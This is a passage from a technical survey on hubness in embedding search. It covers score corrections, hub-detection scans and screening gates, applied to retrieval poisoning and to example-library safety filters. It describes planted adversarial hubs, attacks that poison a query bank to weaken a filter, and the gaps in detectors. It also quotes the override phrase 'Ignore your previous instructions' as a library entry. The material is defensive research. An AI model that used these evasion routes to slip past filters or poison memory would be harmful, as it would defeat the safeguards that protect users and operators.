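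Merging related memories is another option. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) describes a system that merged a memory of a nut allergy with a note about baking. The merged entry then ranked first for a related request. This is a single example, and merging too many subjects into one entry might create a new generic hub.

Retrieving more memories is less dependable. In *MINTEval* (2026), an agent did best with five retrieved documents under one embedding model and about 50 under another. A longer list of results is more likely to include a specific memory, but it also brings in more irrelevant text.

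Many systems already filter by time, task or type of memory before they compare embeddings, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026). A time filter can remove old hubs, but it would also remove the record of an allergy that the user mentioned two years ago. Time filters therefore suit temporary information better than lasting constraints.

Filtering by source mainly defends against planted entries. Dash and colleagues propose recording where each memory came from and giving less weight to untrusted sources, but they did not measure the effect. Such a filter would leave many natural hubs in place, because generic notes like those in the example can come from the user's own conversations.

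## Correcting similarity scores to reduce hubness

An operator can weaken hubs without deleting anything by changing how the system scores its items. Most corrections lower the score of an item that is close to queries in general:

corrected score(q, x) = s(q, x) − p(x)

Here s(q, x) is the similarity between a query q and an item x, and p(x) is a penalty that grows with the item's closeness to queries. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the penalty and which queries that requires. A few change the embeddings instead.

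The penalty adds almost no computation to a search. The operator can append −p(x) to each item's embedding and a 1 to each query's. Their dot product is then the corrected score, so any index that ranks by dot product can apply the penalty.

### Removing the shared direction

The embeddings of an anisotropic model have a long average μ, which gives the items that point towards it an advantage. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compare two ways of removing it from an embedding e. One subtracts the average and rescales the result to length 1:

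e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

The other removes only the part of e that points along the average, where u = μ/‖μ‖:

e′ = (e − (e · u)u) / ‖e − (e · u)u‖

Both methods need only a sample of texts and one pass over the index. Ren and colleagues estimated μ from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. An item's average cosine with the queries depends on the queries' centroid, so an average taken from documents removes the item's whole advantage only if queries and documents lie in the same region.

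The gains are small. Across 38 text models, the second method clearly improved retrieval in 22, harmed it in four and made little difference in twelve. Five models from one company, Snowflake, accounted for about four-fifths of the total retrieval gain, and the researchers had deliberately added models with long averages. In a closer comparison of five models, the overall change ranged from −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points. These are task scores, which do not measure how much hubness fell.

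Whitening also rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. It lowered the scores of all five models by 0.64 to 5.18 points, which suggests that some of the unevenness carries useful information. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise reports that more evenly spread embeddings tend to help retrieval but can be less suitable for classification and clustering. Removing only the average seems safe for classification, since Ren and colleagues found that it improved results in 29 of the 38 models and clearly harmed them in none.

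Centring has worked less well in searches across media. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) tried a centring method in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* and did not find it effective.

### Local scaling and mutual proximity

Two older methods compare the distance between two points with the distances that are usual around each of them. Local scaling uses the average distance μ_x from a point x to its K nearest neighbours. *GICDM* gives this version, where μ̄ is the average of μ_x over all points:

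d′(x, y) = d(x, y) × μ̄ / √(μ_x μ_y)

A central point has closer neighbours than most, so its μ_x is small and the formula increases its distance from every other point. If μ_x is 0.8 for a hub and 1 for all other points, a distance of 1 from the hub becomes about 1.12. An iterative version repeats the calculation until every point has nearly the same average. In tests on 16 combinations of image encoder and collection, ten rounds brought every point within 0.17% of the overall average.

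Mutual proximity, which Schnitzer and colleagues introduced in 2012, turns a distance d between x and y into a probability. If D_x is the distance from x to a random other point, and the two distances are treated as independent, then

MP(x, y) = P(D_x > d) × P(D_y > d)

Suppose a hub and an ordinary item are equally far from a query, and 99% of items are farther from the query than they are. Because the hub is close to many points, only 70% of points are farther from it than the query is, so it scores 0.99 × 0.70, or 0.69. For the ordinary item, 98% of points are farther away than the query, so it scores 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.97, and ranks higher.

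The exact methods require the distance between every pair of points, or about 50 million distances for 10,000 items and 500 billion for a million. Feldbauer and colleagues provide approximations for which the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of items.

*GICDM* compared these corrections on 17 encoder-collection pairs, 16 with images and one with music. The table gives averages for lists of five neighbours.

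| Correction | Places taken by the top 1% | Never retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 20% |
| Scaling to length 1 | 6.0% | 12% |
| Mutual proximity (approximate) | 4.5% | 8% |
| Local scaling, original form | 4.1% | 5% |
| CSLS | 3.2% | 4% |
| Subtracting the distance to a local centroid | 3.3% | 1% |
| Local scaling, form shown above | 3.1% | 3% |
| The same, repeated | 1.7% | 0% |

The repeated version was best in all 17 cases. The comparison used the neighbourhood size that gave the least hubness for each method, so an operator who has to fix the size in advance may do slightly worse. More even counts do not guarantee better results, but there is some evidence that they helped here. After an extended version of this correction, a score for the realism of generated images agreed better with human judgement, with the correlation rising from 0.67 to 0.82 for DINOv3 embeddings of ImageNet.

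### A hub losing first place under CSLS

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) applies the same idea to similarities between queries and items. Researchers developed it for translating words without a dictionary. Its formula is

CSLS(q, x) = 2s(q, x) − r(q) − r(x)

where r(q) is the average similarity between q and its K nearest items, and r(x) is the average similarity between x and its K nearest queries. An item scores well if it is closer to this query than it usually is to its nearest queries.

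The next table shows invented cosines for four queries and four items. A, B and C are the right answers to queries 1, 2 and 3, and the hub H is the right answer only to query 4. K is 2, so the r column gives the average of the two highest cosines in each row, and the r row gives the same average for each column.

| Query | H | A | B | C | r(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
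| 2 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| r(x) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | |

H ranks first by cosine similarity for every query. For query 1, H's corrected score is 2 × 0.62 − 0.61 − 0.75 = −0.12, and A's is 2 × 0.60 − 0.61 − 0.45 = 0.14.

| Query | H | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | **0.14** | −0.46 | −0.58 |
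| 2 | −0.09 | −0.55 | **0.13** | −0.47 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.52 | **0.14** |
| 4 | **0.39** | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.53 |

H loses first place for the three queries to which it is irrelevant and keeps it for the fourth. The term r(q) is the same for every item in a row, so it does not affect the ranking. Ranking by CSLS is therefore the same as ranking by s(q, x) − r(x)/2, a similarity minus a penalty.

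*MINER* uses CSLS with K = 10 to search photographs. Its results were almost the same with K = 5 or 20, but with K = 1 the correct photograph ranked first about one percentage point less often. The paper calculates r(x) from all the test queries at once, which a live system cannot do because its queries arrive one at a time.

### Querybank normalisation

Bogolin and colleagues replace the unknown future queries with a query bank, a stored sample of typical ones. Their framework, querybank normalisation (QB-Norm), can use CSLS or several other formulas. One of these is the inverted softmax, which divides an item's score for the query by the sum of its scores over all bank queries b:

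IS(q, x) = exp(β s(q, x)) / Σ_b exp(β s(b, x))

The setting β controls how far the bank queries closest to x dominate the sum, and Bogolin and colleagues mostly set it to 20. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, point out that this gives the same ranking as

s(q, x) − (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(β s(b, x))

so the inverted softmax also subtracts a penalty from each item.

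As a safeguard, QB-Norm's preferred version lists every item that ranks first for at least one bank query. If the uncorrected top result for a new query is on that list, the system applies the inverted softmax to all items. Otherwise, it keeps the original ranking.

Without correction, a search of MSR-VTT, a collection of short captioned videos, ranked the right video first for 14.9% of captions. Correcting the scores with a bank of 60,000 training captions raised this to 17.3%, nearly the 17.5% achieved with the test captions themselves. Stronger models also improved, with CLIP2Video rising from 45.6% to 47.2% on a smaller version of the same test. Correction reduced the skewness of the counts from 0.939 to 0.509 on MSR-VTT and from 0.56 to 0.16 on MS COCO.

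The effect of the correction depends heavily on the source of the bank. Bogolin and colleagues repeated the MSR-VTT test with banks of 5,000 captions from different sources. The table gives the share of captions for which the right video ranked first. Without correction, that share was 14.9%.

| Source of the bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
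| A similar video collection | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Descriptions of film scenes | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| The same collection, narrowly chosen | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

With the last two banks, CSLS and the inverted softmax did worse than no correction. The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the video collection, so the corrections penalised those videos and left hubs elsewhere untouched. The narrowly chosen captions came from the right collection but had the same defect, because the researchers picked the ones that retrieved the fewest different videos. The safeguard prevented the loss but gave no improvement. An operator should therefore check that a bank retrieves most of the index, not just that it comes from a similar source.

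### Sinkhorn normalisation with two banks

The inverted softmax gives every bank query the same weight. Sinkhorn normalisation adjusts the weights of queries and items together until each query and each item has an equal share of the total. For a bank of N queries and an index of m items, let E(b, x) = exp(s(b, x)/τ), where τ plays the part of 1/β. Starting with v(x) = 1 for every item, the method repeats two steps:

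u(b) = 1 / (N Σ_x E(b, x) v(x))

v(x) = 1 / (m Σ_b E(b, x) u(b))

The method then ranks items by s(q, x) + τ ln v(x). A hub has a large sum in the second step, so its v(x) is small, which lowers its score.

Forcing equal shares can cause errors if the bank contains queries about subjects missing from the index. Such a query must still distribute its full share among the items, which wrongly penalizes the nearest ones. Pan and colleagues therefore add a second bank of items from the training data, which can absorb these queries' shares during the calculation, and discard its weights afterwards.

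The table gives the share of captions for which the right image or video ranked first. CLIP searched the Flickr30K photographs, and a related model searched the MSR-VTT videos.

| Correction | Queries in the bank | Flickr30K | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.8% | 43.9% |
| Inverted softmax | Test queries | 66.8% | 46.4% |
| Sinkhorn | Test queries | 69.3% | 49.2% |
| Inverted softmax | Training queries | 65.1% | 44.8% |
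| Sinkhorn, one bank | Training queries | 66.3% | 44.5% |
| Sinkhorn, two banks | Training queries | 67.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain on photographs remains when the system has no access to the test queries, but the gain on videos shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.3. A published gain that relies on test queries can therefore be much larger than the gain in a live system. The two-bank method also needs a large bank. When the bank was smaller than the set of test queries, the simpler inverted softmax did better.

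### Changing the embeddings or the training

Nielsen and Hansen tested mutual proximity on text. In the earlier example, this correction evened out most counts but left a few very large hubs, which were the blank texts in the newsgroup collection.

Nielsen and Hansen also changed the embeddings directly. Their method, f-norm, replaces the values at each position in the embedding with random draws from a normal distribution, keeping the texts ranked in the same order at that position. It then scales each embedding to length 1. The result resembles points spread evenly over a sphere, which do not form hubs. Applying f-norm and then mutual proximity reduced the skewness in that example from 8.79 to 0.42, and each blank text appeared in 4 to 17 lists.

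For four pretrained models, the combination lowered the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier on 20 Newsgroups from 29.5–32.4% to 27.2–30.0%. Accuracy hardly changed on news articles and Yahoo questions, where the initial skewness was only about 2. Nielsen and Hansen also trained 540 models themselves, and the combination reduced errors in every case where the initial skewness was above 3. They suggest that at low hubness it damages the learned structure more than it helps. These results are the most relevant to a filter that votes on labels, because they measure classification of text. However, f-norm processed the test texts together with the stored ones, so a live filter would need a fixed version of the transformation.

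Changing how a model is trained is a less certain way to reduce hubness. Models trained with embeddings of length 1 tended to have a slightly lower Robin Hood index, but the choice of distance measure in training did not predict errors well.

### When equal counts are the wrong aim

Most of the gains above come from tests that suit these methods unusually well. Each MS COCO photograph has five captions, so a perfect search would rank every photograph first equally often. Sinkhorn normalisation explicitly assumes this even distribution, and the other methods also shift results towards it.

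An example library does not have this property. One stored scam message may be the right match for thousands of reports a week, while an example of a rare threat may be right for none. If the bank contains the same mix of harmful messages as the traffic, a correction would penalise the scam example for matching the reports it should match. A bank of ordinary harmless messages seems better, because the correction would then penalise the harmful examples most likely to cause false alarms. This is an inference from the formulas, since nobody seems to have tested these corrections in a safety filter.

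This reasoning does not apply to examples labelled safe. They should be close to harmless messages, so correcting their scores against a bank of harmless messages would wrongly penalise the most useful ones. But penalising only the harmful examples in a mixed library would shift every vote towards "safe", so the operator would have to check how many attacks the filter then misses.

### QB-Norm against adversarial hubs

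Zhang and colleagues altered an image so that it ranked first for most captions, and tested whether QB-Norm would stop it. They recalculated the correction after adding each hub, which is the most favourable case for the defence.

| Hub | Queries | First place, without and with QB-Norm | Top ten, without and with QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All captions | 85.1% → 0.0% | 99.0% → 12.2% |
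| Aimed at a shared word | Captions with that word | 28.6% → 22.9% | 61.7% → 53.6% |
| Aimed at similar meanings | Captions in that cluster | 100% → 95.3% | 100% → 99.0% |

With the correction applied against the universal hub, a correct photograph ranked first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more often than before the attack. But the hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions. This is likely due to the safeguard, which keeps the original ranking when the top result is not on the list of suspected hubs. If a correct photograph that is not on the list scores slightly higher than the hub, the hub stays in second place, where it could still count toward a filter's decision.

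The hub aimed at similar meanings survived because the penalty depends on how much of the bank lies near an item. Suppose the bank has 5,000 captions and β = 20. The hub's topic is one of 1,000, so only about five captions in the bank concern it. The cosines in the first two rows below are close to those Zhang and colleagues measured for ImageBind, and those in the third row are invented. The penalties follow from the inverted softmax.

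| Item | Cosine with the query | Cosines with the bank | Penalty | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct photograph | 0.31 | 5 at 0.31, the rest at 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Universal hub | 0.39 | All at 0.39 | 0.82 | −0.43 |
| Hub aimed at the query's topic | 0.60 | 5 at 0.60, the rest at 0.10 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

The universal hub is close to all 5,000 captions, and the resulting penalty far outweighs its lead of 0.08 over the photograph. The targeted hub has a lead of 0.29 and is close to only five captions, so it still ranks first after the penalty.

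To push the targeted hub's score below the photograph's, the bank would need a larger share of captions on the attacked topic. A bank ten times as large with the same mix of subjects would not help, because it would raise all three penalties by the same amount. With 50 captions on the attacked topic out of 5,000, the hub's score would drop to about −0.20, below the photograph's, as long as most of the added captions were not also close to the photograph. But the defender does not know which topic the attacker will choose, and no bank can increase every topic's share at once.

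Versions of the correction that use less computation give weaker protection. With a faster variant that uses only part of the bank, the universal hub reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions. If the operator recalculates the correction only periodically, a new hub has no penalty until the next update. Zhang and colleagues consider constant recalculation too computationally demanding for large search systems. It is much less demanding for an example library with a few thousand entries, since calculating the penalty for a new entry requires only its similarity to each bank query.

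### Three corrections against planted vectors

Li and colleagues, who planted vectors near the centres of clusters, tested three corrections that change the embeddings. Centred normalisation subtracts the average embedding from each embedding and scales the result to length 1, as in the first formula for removing the shared direction. Z-score normalisation, in its usual form, subtracts the average of an embedding's own numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. The third method, noHub, recalculates the embeddings to spread them evenly over a sphere while trying to keep neighbours together. The table shows the share of top-10 places that malicious vectors filled and the search recall for Contriever embeddings.

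| Collection | Malicious share: Z-score | Centred | noHub | Recall: Z-score | Centred | noHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 85.8% | 58.7% | 5.5% |
| MS MARCO | 65.4% | 12.3% | 13.9% | 89.7% | 76.7% | 11.4% |
| Natural Questions | 68.7% | 10.0% | 47.3% | 87.5% | 66.8% | 10.4% |

Z-score normalisation did not work as a defence, as the malicious share on MS MARCO was 65% with it in place. Without any defence, the share was 55% when the attacker used the stored embeddings and 39% when the attacker used public questions. Li and colleagues do not say which version of their attack the table covers, but 65% is worse than either figure. This makes sense because the method adjusts each embedding by its own average and leaves the centre of the data largely in place.

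Centred normalisation gave the best compromise, though its recall of 59% to 77% looks like a large drop. This is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' finding that the same operation slightly improved average task scores in all five models they compared. The two studies may measure different things. Li and colleagues treat the results of exact search as the ground truth for nearest neighbours, so their recall probably counts how many of the original top ten remain. Replacing an irrelevant natural hub with a better passage would then lower recall, so the actual loss of relevance could be much smaller than the table suggests. noHub kept at most about one in nine of the original results, so it seems likely to seriously harm retrieval under any measure.

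### Setting a threshold for corrected scores

A corrected score is on a different scale from a cosine. In the example with the query bank, the correct photograph's score went from 0.31 to −0.14, so a filter that kept its old threshold of 0.70 would flag nothing. The operator has to choose a new threshold using harmless and harmful messages that were not in the bank, and compare the corrected filter's false alarms and missed attacks with those of the uncorrected filter.

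The new threshold can also stop working when the library changes. In the CSLS example, A scores 0.14 for query 1. If the operator deletes H, the two items nearest to the query have cosines of 0.60 and 0.30, so r(q) drops from 0.61 to 0.45 and A's score rises to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.20, the filter would now flag a message that it previously passed. Adding near-duplicates of an attack instead raises r(q) for messages that resemble it, so the filter becomes less likely to flag the attacks that its library covers best.

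Leaving out r(q) avoids this problem. The rule s(q, x) − p(x) ≥ τ is the same as s(q, x) ≥ τ + p(x), which gives each entry its own threshold, as in the earlier example with ten generic entries. p(x) does not depend on the other entries if it is computed from a fixed bank with CSLS or the inverted softmax, but it does in Sinkhorn normalisation because all the entries share one total.

*GICDM* gives a reason to keep a term for the query. Ranking neighbours does not require one, but judging whether a distance is small does, because normal distances differ between dense and sparse regions. However, the paper's term made points far from all the data look typical, because it rescales each new point so that the average distance to its neighbours matches that of the real data. The researchers had to add a test that rejects such points. In a safety filter, the same effect could make a harmless message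 that resembles nothing in the library appear to match an attack.

A filter that takes an unweighted vote among the top k examples uses only the ranking, so it needs no new threshold after the correction. But if the system retrieves only five examples by cosine similarity and then corrects their scores, reordering them doesn't change the vote. For the correction to have an effect, the system must either search by the corrected score or retrieve a much longer list first.

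The query bank becomes part of the filter. If the operator refreshes it from live traffic, an attacker could send many harmless-looking messages close to one stored example to raise that example's penalty, then send the real attack. This has not been shown in practice, but it follows from the formulas. Keeping the bank fixed between reviews and limiting how many messages it takes from any one account would make such an attack harder. The operator should retest the threshold after every change to the bank, the library or the embedding model.

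## Finding hubs in an index and screening new entries

Score corrections weaken hubs but leave them in the index. To find and review them, an operator can scan the index from time to time or test each new entry before adding it. Both methods involve running probe queries to see which items come back too often. With either method, it is hard to tell a planted hub from a useful general entry.

### Counting hits and scoring outliers

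A scan counts how many top-k lists each item appears in and flags counts far above normal. The mean and standard deviation are poor measures of normal because hubs inflate both. Suppose eleven items have counts of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 80 and 90. The mean is 19.3 and the standard deviation is 31.1, so even the largest count is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rule that flags counts more than three standard deviations above the mean would miss both hubs.

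A score based on the median avoids this problem:

z(x) = (N_k(x) − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the counts from their median. The factor 1.4826 scales the MAD to match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the example, the median is 5 and the MAD is 1, so the two hubs score 51 and 57.

The score fails if there are too few probes. When more than half of the items have a count of zero, the median is zero and the MAD usually is too, so the formula divides by zero. The denominator then needs a minimum value, which largely determines the scores.

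Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, prove how many probes are enough to find the largest hub. Suppose that it ranks first for a share p₁ of all queries, that the next most frequent item ranks first for a share p₂, and that the index has n items. If the number of randomly chosen probes s satisfies

s ≥ 2 ln n / (√p₁ − √p₂)²

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, no other item has a higher count than the hub. For 100,000 items and p₂ = 0.2%, a hub that ranks first for 20% of queries needs about 140 probes, while one that ranks first for 1% needs about 7,500. Broad hubs are therefore cheap to find. In tests on four data sets with Euclidean distance, a method that sampled 10% of the points found at least 85% of the ten largest hubs.

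### Cisco's detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* describes an open-source scanner released by the networking company Cisco. By default, the scanner makes half of its probes from randomly chosen stored items and half from the centres of clusters of stored items, and an operator can add real queries. It gives more weight to hits near the top of a results list and converts the totals to a median-based score. That weighting suits a search engine, but in a filter that takes an unweighted vote, the fifth result counts as much as the first.

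A second test measures how widely an item's hits spread over different subjects. The tool groups the probes into C clusters and calculates the share p_c of the item's hits that comes from each cluster. The spread is

−Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C

which is 1 if the hits are even across all clusters and 0 if they all come from one. With ten clusters, an item with 90% of its hits in one cluster and 10% in another scores 0.14. In Cisco's tests, hubs aimed at all queries scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

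The third test adds random noise to the probes and checks whether the item keeps its hits. Cisco reasons that a central item should keep them, while an ordinary item should lose them as the probes drift to other subjects. Hubs optimised to attract queries lost less than 4% of their hits, but hubs made by averaging stored embeddings lost up to 68%. This evidence is confusing because the tool treats high stability as suspicious, yet the paper credits the test with catching the unstable hubs made by averaging. The noise was also extreme, since a standard deviation of 0.15 in each of 512 dimensions makes it about 3.4 times as long as the query. The default of 0.01 is much lower.

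The tool computes a weighted sum of the results, with weights of 1 for the hit score, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability. It can also look for near-duplicates, scan one topic at a time and count hits across modalities, such as a text query retrieving an image.

### How well the scan works

Cisco planted ten hubs in each of two image collections and five in a collection of financial texts. Each collection had about 5,000 items. The hubs were embeddings that the researchers had optimised directly, not embeddings of real files. The scan used 10,000 probes and k = 20.

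| Collection | Share of items flagged | Planted hubs found | Flagged items that were planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photographs of dishes) | 0.2% | 90% | 90% |
| Food-101 | 0.4% | 100% | 50% |
| MS COCO (photographs) | 0.2% | 90% | 90% |
| MS COCO | 0.4% | 100% | 50% |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

Flagging 0.4% of these collections means reading 20 items, but flagging 0.4% of a million-item index means reading 4,000. The tool also labels the top 1% of items as high risk by default, so it flags some items even in a clean index.

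Cisco scanned a million MS MARCO passages to see how a clean index behaves. The 99.9th percentile of the scores was 5.0, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17, so Cisco concludes that a threshold of 10 would separate them. However, the planted hubs' scores come from the small collections, which had about 40 result places per item. With the same settings, the million passages had 0.2 places each, so at least 80% of them had no hits. A hub that attracts most queries would still stand out in such an index, but the comparison gives little information about weaker hubs.

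Detection also gets worse when planted items make up a large part of the index, because they shift the baseline and compete with one another for places in the search results. Cisco measured the AUC of the hit score alone, which is the chance that a planted hub outscores an ordinary item. Across five collections, the AUC was 1.00 when planted items made up at most 2% of the index, and it averaged 0.92 at 10% and 0.82 at 30%. Cisco considers the larger shares unlikely and easy to notice by other means. That is reasonable for an index of a million documents, but 10% of a library of 500 examples is only 50 entries, which one campaign of false reports could supply.

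### Testing an entry before adding it

A hub can affect results from the moment it enters the index until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, close this gap by scoring each new item before it becomes searchable. For each of M probes q_j, the system stores τ_j, the similarity between the probe and its k-th nearest item. A new item d would enter that probe's top k if it is more similar than τ_j, so its score is

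h(d) = (1/M) × (number of probes with d · q_j > τ_j)

The gate admits the item if h(d) is below a limit θ and otherwise quarantines it for review. In the six-item example at the start, a new item at (1, 1) would be closer to six of the ten queries than their current second-nearest items are, so h(d) would be 0.6.

The system has to update τ_j whenever an item enters or leaves a probe's top k. Pathak and Sharma keep the 50 best similarities for each probe, so the system rarely has to search the whole index again. Scoring and updating took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document, or about 3%. The share is small mainly because computing the embedding took 26.4 milliseconds. If the embeddings are already computed, the gate adds 45% to the insertion time, which would still be trivial for an example library that grows by a few entries a day.

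Their main test used 100,000 financial and biomedical documents, 5,571 probes and k = 10. They set θ so that the gate flagged 1% of a separate sample of ordinary documents. The attacks were optimised for queries that were not among the probes.

| Items tested | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Planted hubs aimed at all queries | 100% |
| Planted hubs aimed at one topic | 100% |
| Planted hubs made from actual text | 91% |
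| Natural hubs | 86% |
| General overviews and definitions | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 0% |

The figure for text is an average over five runs, of which the lowest was 79%. The topic hubs in the table reached 59% of the queries on their subject. When Pathak and Sharma made the hubs less conspicuous, so that they reached only 25% of those queries, the gate still caught 92.5%.

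Results also depend on the embedding model. The gate caught every topic hub with four of five models but only 58% with e5-large-v2. That model's embeddings were the most anisotropic of the five, but anisotropy alone is a poor explanation, because GTE-large's were almost as anisotropic and the gate missed no topic hubs with it. An operator who changes the embedding model should test the gate again with planted hubs.

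### Natural hubs look like planted ones

The 86% in the table illustrates the main difficulty with any defence that counts hits. On a second collection of general web text, the gate flagged 94% of natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the score cannot distinguish natural hubs from planted ones, because both appear in many lists.

Much of this follows from the definitions. Natural hubs are the 1% of documents with the highest k-occurrences, and the limit was set to flag about 1% of documents using nearly the same count. A gate that measured k-occurrences perfectly would therefore flag almost all natural hubs. If 1.2% of the 100,000 documents exceed the limit, natural hubs account for some 860 of the roughly 1,200 flagged. The overall false-positive rate is low, but most of the false positives are among the documents the system retrieves most often.

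The limit, θ, was also very low at 0.0007, which a document could reach by entering the lists of only about four of the 5,571 probes. The median natural hub scored 0.0011 (six probes), and 99% of natural hubs scored no more than 0.0029 (16 probes). The topic hubs in the table averaged 0.066 (about 370 probes), so a limit of 0.003 would have admitted nearly all the natural hubs and probably still caught most of those planted ones. The claim that the score cannot separate the two groups seems too strong for broad planted hubs, though it holds for weaker ones. The less conspicuous topic hubs averaged about 60 probes, and some had already escaped the limit of 0.0007.

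Checking an item's source could help with the remaining cases, but it cannot replace the count. Pathak and Sharma point out that a rule rejecting everything from untrusted sources keeps false positives at 1% only if 99% of legitimate sources are already trusted. In Cisco's announcement of its tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content. That would catch hidden instructions, but not a planted example that looks legitimate.

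### Screening an example library

A general entry may be one of the most valuable in an example library. "Ignore your previous instructions" resembles thousands of real attacks, so it should appear in many nearest-neighbor lists. A gate that quarantined every entry that appears frequently would remove examples like this first.

Unlike most document indexes, a safety filter has labels, which the operator can use to split the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a library has 1,000 entries, k = 5, and the operator runs 2,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful probes. The average entry appears in ten result lists for each kind of probe. Both entries below are labelled harmful.

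| Entry | Lists for harmless probes | Lists for harmful probes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your previous instructions" | 15 | 400 | 10.4% |
| A vague request for help with anything | 385 | 30 | 10.4% |

A gate that uses the combined score treats both entries the same, because each scores about 21 times the average. Separate scores show that the first entry works as intended and that the second would mostly cause false alarms. For entries labelled safe, the operator should look at the harmful probes instead, because such an entry could wrongly help to clear those inputs.

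With separate scores, it also matters less whether someone planted the entry, because an entry that appears for 385 harmless messages causes the same false alarms whether an attacker designed it or a moderator wrote it carelessly. Intent still affects what the operator does next, since a planted entry is a reason to check everything else from the same source, while a careless one may only need rewording or its own stricter threshold. No study appears to have tested a gate like this on a safety filter.

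If a filter flags any message close enough to a harmful example, the operator can replace every τ_j with the filter's threshold τ. The score on harmless probes is then the share of harmless messages that the new entry would flag.

Numerical limits set on a large index are too low for a small one. An average document entered 0.01% of the lists in the test with 100,000 documents, but an average entry in a library of 1,000 would enter 0.5% with k = 5, so a limit of 0.0007 would quarantine most entries. A small library also makes it hard to set a limit for 1% false positives, because only about ten of its entries lie in the top 1%. When scoring existing entries to set the limit, the operator must first remove each one from the index, as Pathak and Sharma did, so that it does not compete with itself.

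An index that screens new entries still needs later scans, because deletions and changes in the traffic can turn an entry that passed screening a year ago into a hub.

### Whether to scan topic by topic

Cisco disagrees with Pathak and Sharma about whether separate scans for each topic help. Cisco's test included ten planted hubs aimed at one topic and 15 harmless hubs that appeared in results for all kinds of queries. A scan that covered all topics and flagged ten items found none of the planted hubs, because the harmless ones filled all ten places. A scan that used only queries on the targeted topic found all ten planted hubs.

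Pathak and Sharma gave each document a median-based score for each of 500 topics and used the highest. Across five embedding models and two collections, this per-topic gate caught no more topic hubs than the global gate in the main tests. On planted text, it caught 85%, compared with 91% for the global gate. With one model, it also flagged 33% of general overviews. They attribute this to anisotropy. If queries on every topic point in similar directions, an item that moves closer to one topic also moves closer to the others, so it cannot stand out in one topic without standing out overall.

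Part of the disagreement comes from how many items each method may flag. In Cisco's test, the global scan had an AUC of 0.995, so on average about 0.5% of ordinary items outscored a targeted hub, or about 25 items in an index of 5,000. A limit that flagged the top 1%, like Pathak and Sharma's, would probably have caught most of the targeted hubs without a topic scan. When Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's detector on their own data, it found every planted hub both with and without topic scans, so the scans could not improve detection.

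The anisotropy explanation is plausible for the hubs they built, which did spill over into other topics. But it implies that topic scans help more with less anisotropic models, and the gain was zero for all five models, including MiniLM, which was much less anisotropic than the rest. The hubs that Zhang and colleagues aimed at captions sharing a word are also a counterexample, because they were prominent among those captions and inconspicuous elsewhere.

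A simpler reason for the null result may be a shortage of probes. The topics that had any queries had about 16 probes each. When most documents have no hits in a topic, the median and MAD are zero, and the minimum denominator that Pathak and Sharma chose makes the score equal to the number of probes that hit the document. A hub that reached 59% of a topic would then score about 9, the same as the strongest 1% of natural hubs. Globally, the same hub had 370 hits and those natural hubs had 16, so the topic score had little chance of beating the global one.

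The probe formula shows when a topic scan is useful. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of traffic and a planted hub ranks first for 60% of the topic's queries. The hub then ranks first for 0.06% of all queries, so a natural hub at 0.2% outranks it however many probes the operator runs. Within the topic, if the next item ranks first for 5% of queries, about 76 probes are enough to identify the planted hub.

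Pathak and Sharma found an exception in a narrow medical collection with only 50 queries. A hub there passed both gates, and the topic version did worse because ordinary documents on the subject were already concentrated. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) tested global limits against groups of planted documents that shared a topic in an index of two million. Limits on k-occurrences and on links in the search graph, both set for 1% false positives, flagged none of them. Pathak and Sharma's follow-up paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), found that their gate stops broad hubs but not coordinated groups of ordinary-looking items, and that monitoring which real queries retrieve new items works much better.

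For a safety filter, it therefore seems sensible to run a global scan first, then add topic scans for the few subjects where a missed detection or false alarm would matter most, such as self-harm or weapons. Each topic needs at least about a hundred probes of its own.

### Probes should resemble real queries

Li and colleagues tested a simple filter against the vectors they had planted near cluster centres. They used 0.1% of the stored vectors from each cluster as probes, with a minimum of one per cluster, and counted how often each vector appeared in the results. They then deleted every vector whose count was more than twice the median. Most counts were zero, so they calculated the median from the positive counts only. With so few probes, that median was probably 1, in which case the filter would have deleted any vector that appeared three or more times.

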